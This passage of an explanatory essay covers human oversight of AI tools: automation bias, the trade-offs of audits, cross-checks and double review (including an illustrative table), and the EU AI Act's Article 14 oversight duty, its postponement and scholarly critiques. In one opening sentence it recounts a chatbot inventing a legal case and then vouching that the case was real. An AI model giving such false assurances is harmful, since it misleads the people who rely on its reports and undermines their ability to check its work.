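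Reviewers never see the other 30 errors, because the tool reported high confidence in those answers. A tool's report of its own certainty can be worthless, as the New York lawyer found when he asked a chatbot whether a case it had invented was real. A less drastic version can work, as the Swedish breast-screening trial shows. There, the AI sent some cases to two radiologists, and one radiologist still read each of the rest.

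The table compares several ways of reviewing the same 100,000 cases. The detection rates are invented, though the low ones reflect how hard it is to stay alert when errors are this rare.

| Measure | Cases people look at | Share of the errors they see that they catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reviews everything | 100,000 | 10% | 90 |
| The same, with 2,000 planted errors | 102,000 | 50% | 50 |
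| Two people review everything independently | 200,000 | 10% each | 81 |
| Random audit of 1% of cases | 1,000 | 80% | 99 |
| Tool refers its least certain 2% | 2,000 | 80% | 44 |
| Automatic cross-check flags 60% of errors and 1% of correct cases | 1,060 | 80% | 52 |

A random audit catches few errors, but it is the only measure in the table that gives an unbiased sample of the tool's work. It can show whether the tool has become less accurate and reveal confident errors that referral would miss. But in the example, the 98,000 cases that the tool doesn't refer contain only 30 errors, so an auditor would have to check about 3,300 cases to find one on average, and far more to get a useful estimate of the error rate.

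Automatic cross-checks avoid the lapses in attention that come with boredom. A program can look up every citation in a brief or compare an invoice with the order, at almost no cost per case. Such checks work best where an independent record exists. A second AI model is a weaker substitute because different models often make the same mistakes. The base-rate problem applies here too, since errors are rare and only about 1 in 18 flags in the example is correct. Staff who learn that the flags are usually wrong may start to dismiss them.

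A second human reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses, but helps less if the two rely on each other. If two people each catch 80 percent of errors and work independently, they catch 96 percent together. But if each counts on the other and catches only 55 percent, they catch about 80 percent together, the same as one careful person working alone. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Two people who look at the same recommendation may also make the same mistake even if neither relies on the other.

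Double checking works in some settings, though it doubles the work. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram and disagreements go to arbitration. Kunar and Watson cite studies in which this procedure found more cancers. The benefit probably depends on the readers judging each mammogram separately, which an employer can arrange by hiding the first reader's answer from the second.

### The legal duty to oversee

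The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets a loan. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

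A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do the most damage in those fields.

None of this applies yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it a few days before the deadline. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless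 their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duty was postponed partly because technical standards were late, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for requiring only that people can be aware of the bias, not that the bias becomes less common, and fear that providers will only add a notice to the manual. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues supports this concern, since most of the students who had only been warned still missed the aid's first failure.

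The duty also falls largely on the wrong party, the company that built the system. Laux and Ruschemeier note that workload, fatigue and working conditions affect automation bias, and the organisation using the system controls these. The Act does require that organisation to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but that provision doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two duties together.

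Even then, proving a breach would be hard. One wrong decision can't show that a reviewer was biased, and staging an experiment after the event would cost too much. Courts would probably have to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, such as how many seconds a reviewer spent on each case. People also sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose a tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews. A provider whose standard is that the lower rate should be at least 80 percent of the higher one will call this unfair, but an employer may disagree.

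Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers who want to avoid accusations of automation bias may design systems that encourage people to override too often. With a tool that is correct 99.9 percent of the time, those overrides would introduce many more errors than they removed.

Htin criticises such laws more broadly for requiring a human overseer to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. If a hospital buys an AI because it finds tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor can't verify its findings by looking at the same image. Htin argues that the overseer then becomes a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for the system's failures, as Uber's operator did in Arizona.

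Htin's remedy builds on a test from American negligence law, under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. This resembles the rule for when a check is worth doing, but it leaves out the share of errors that the check catches. If reviewers catch 10 percent of a tool's errors, a duty to review every case prevents only a tenth of the harm, however large the loss. Htin would therefore hold organisations liable if they put a person in charge without training that person for failures or designing the work so that the person can notice one.

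Whether human oversight requirements work depends on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist can establish that an overseer exists and has a stop button. Regulators could plant errors to measure how many mistakes that person catches, and airports already collect this kind of evidence every day.
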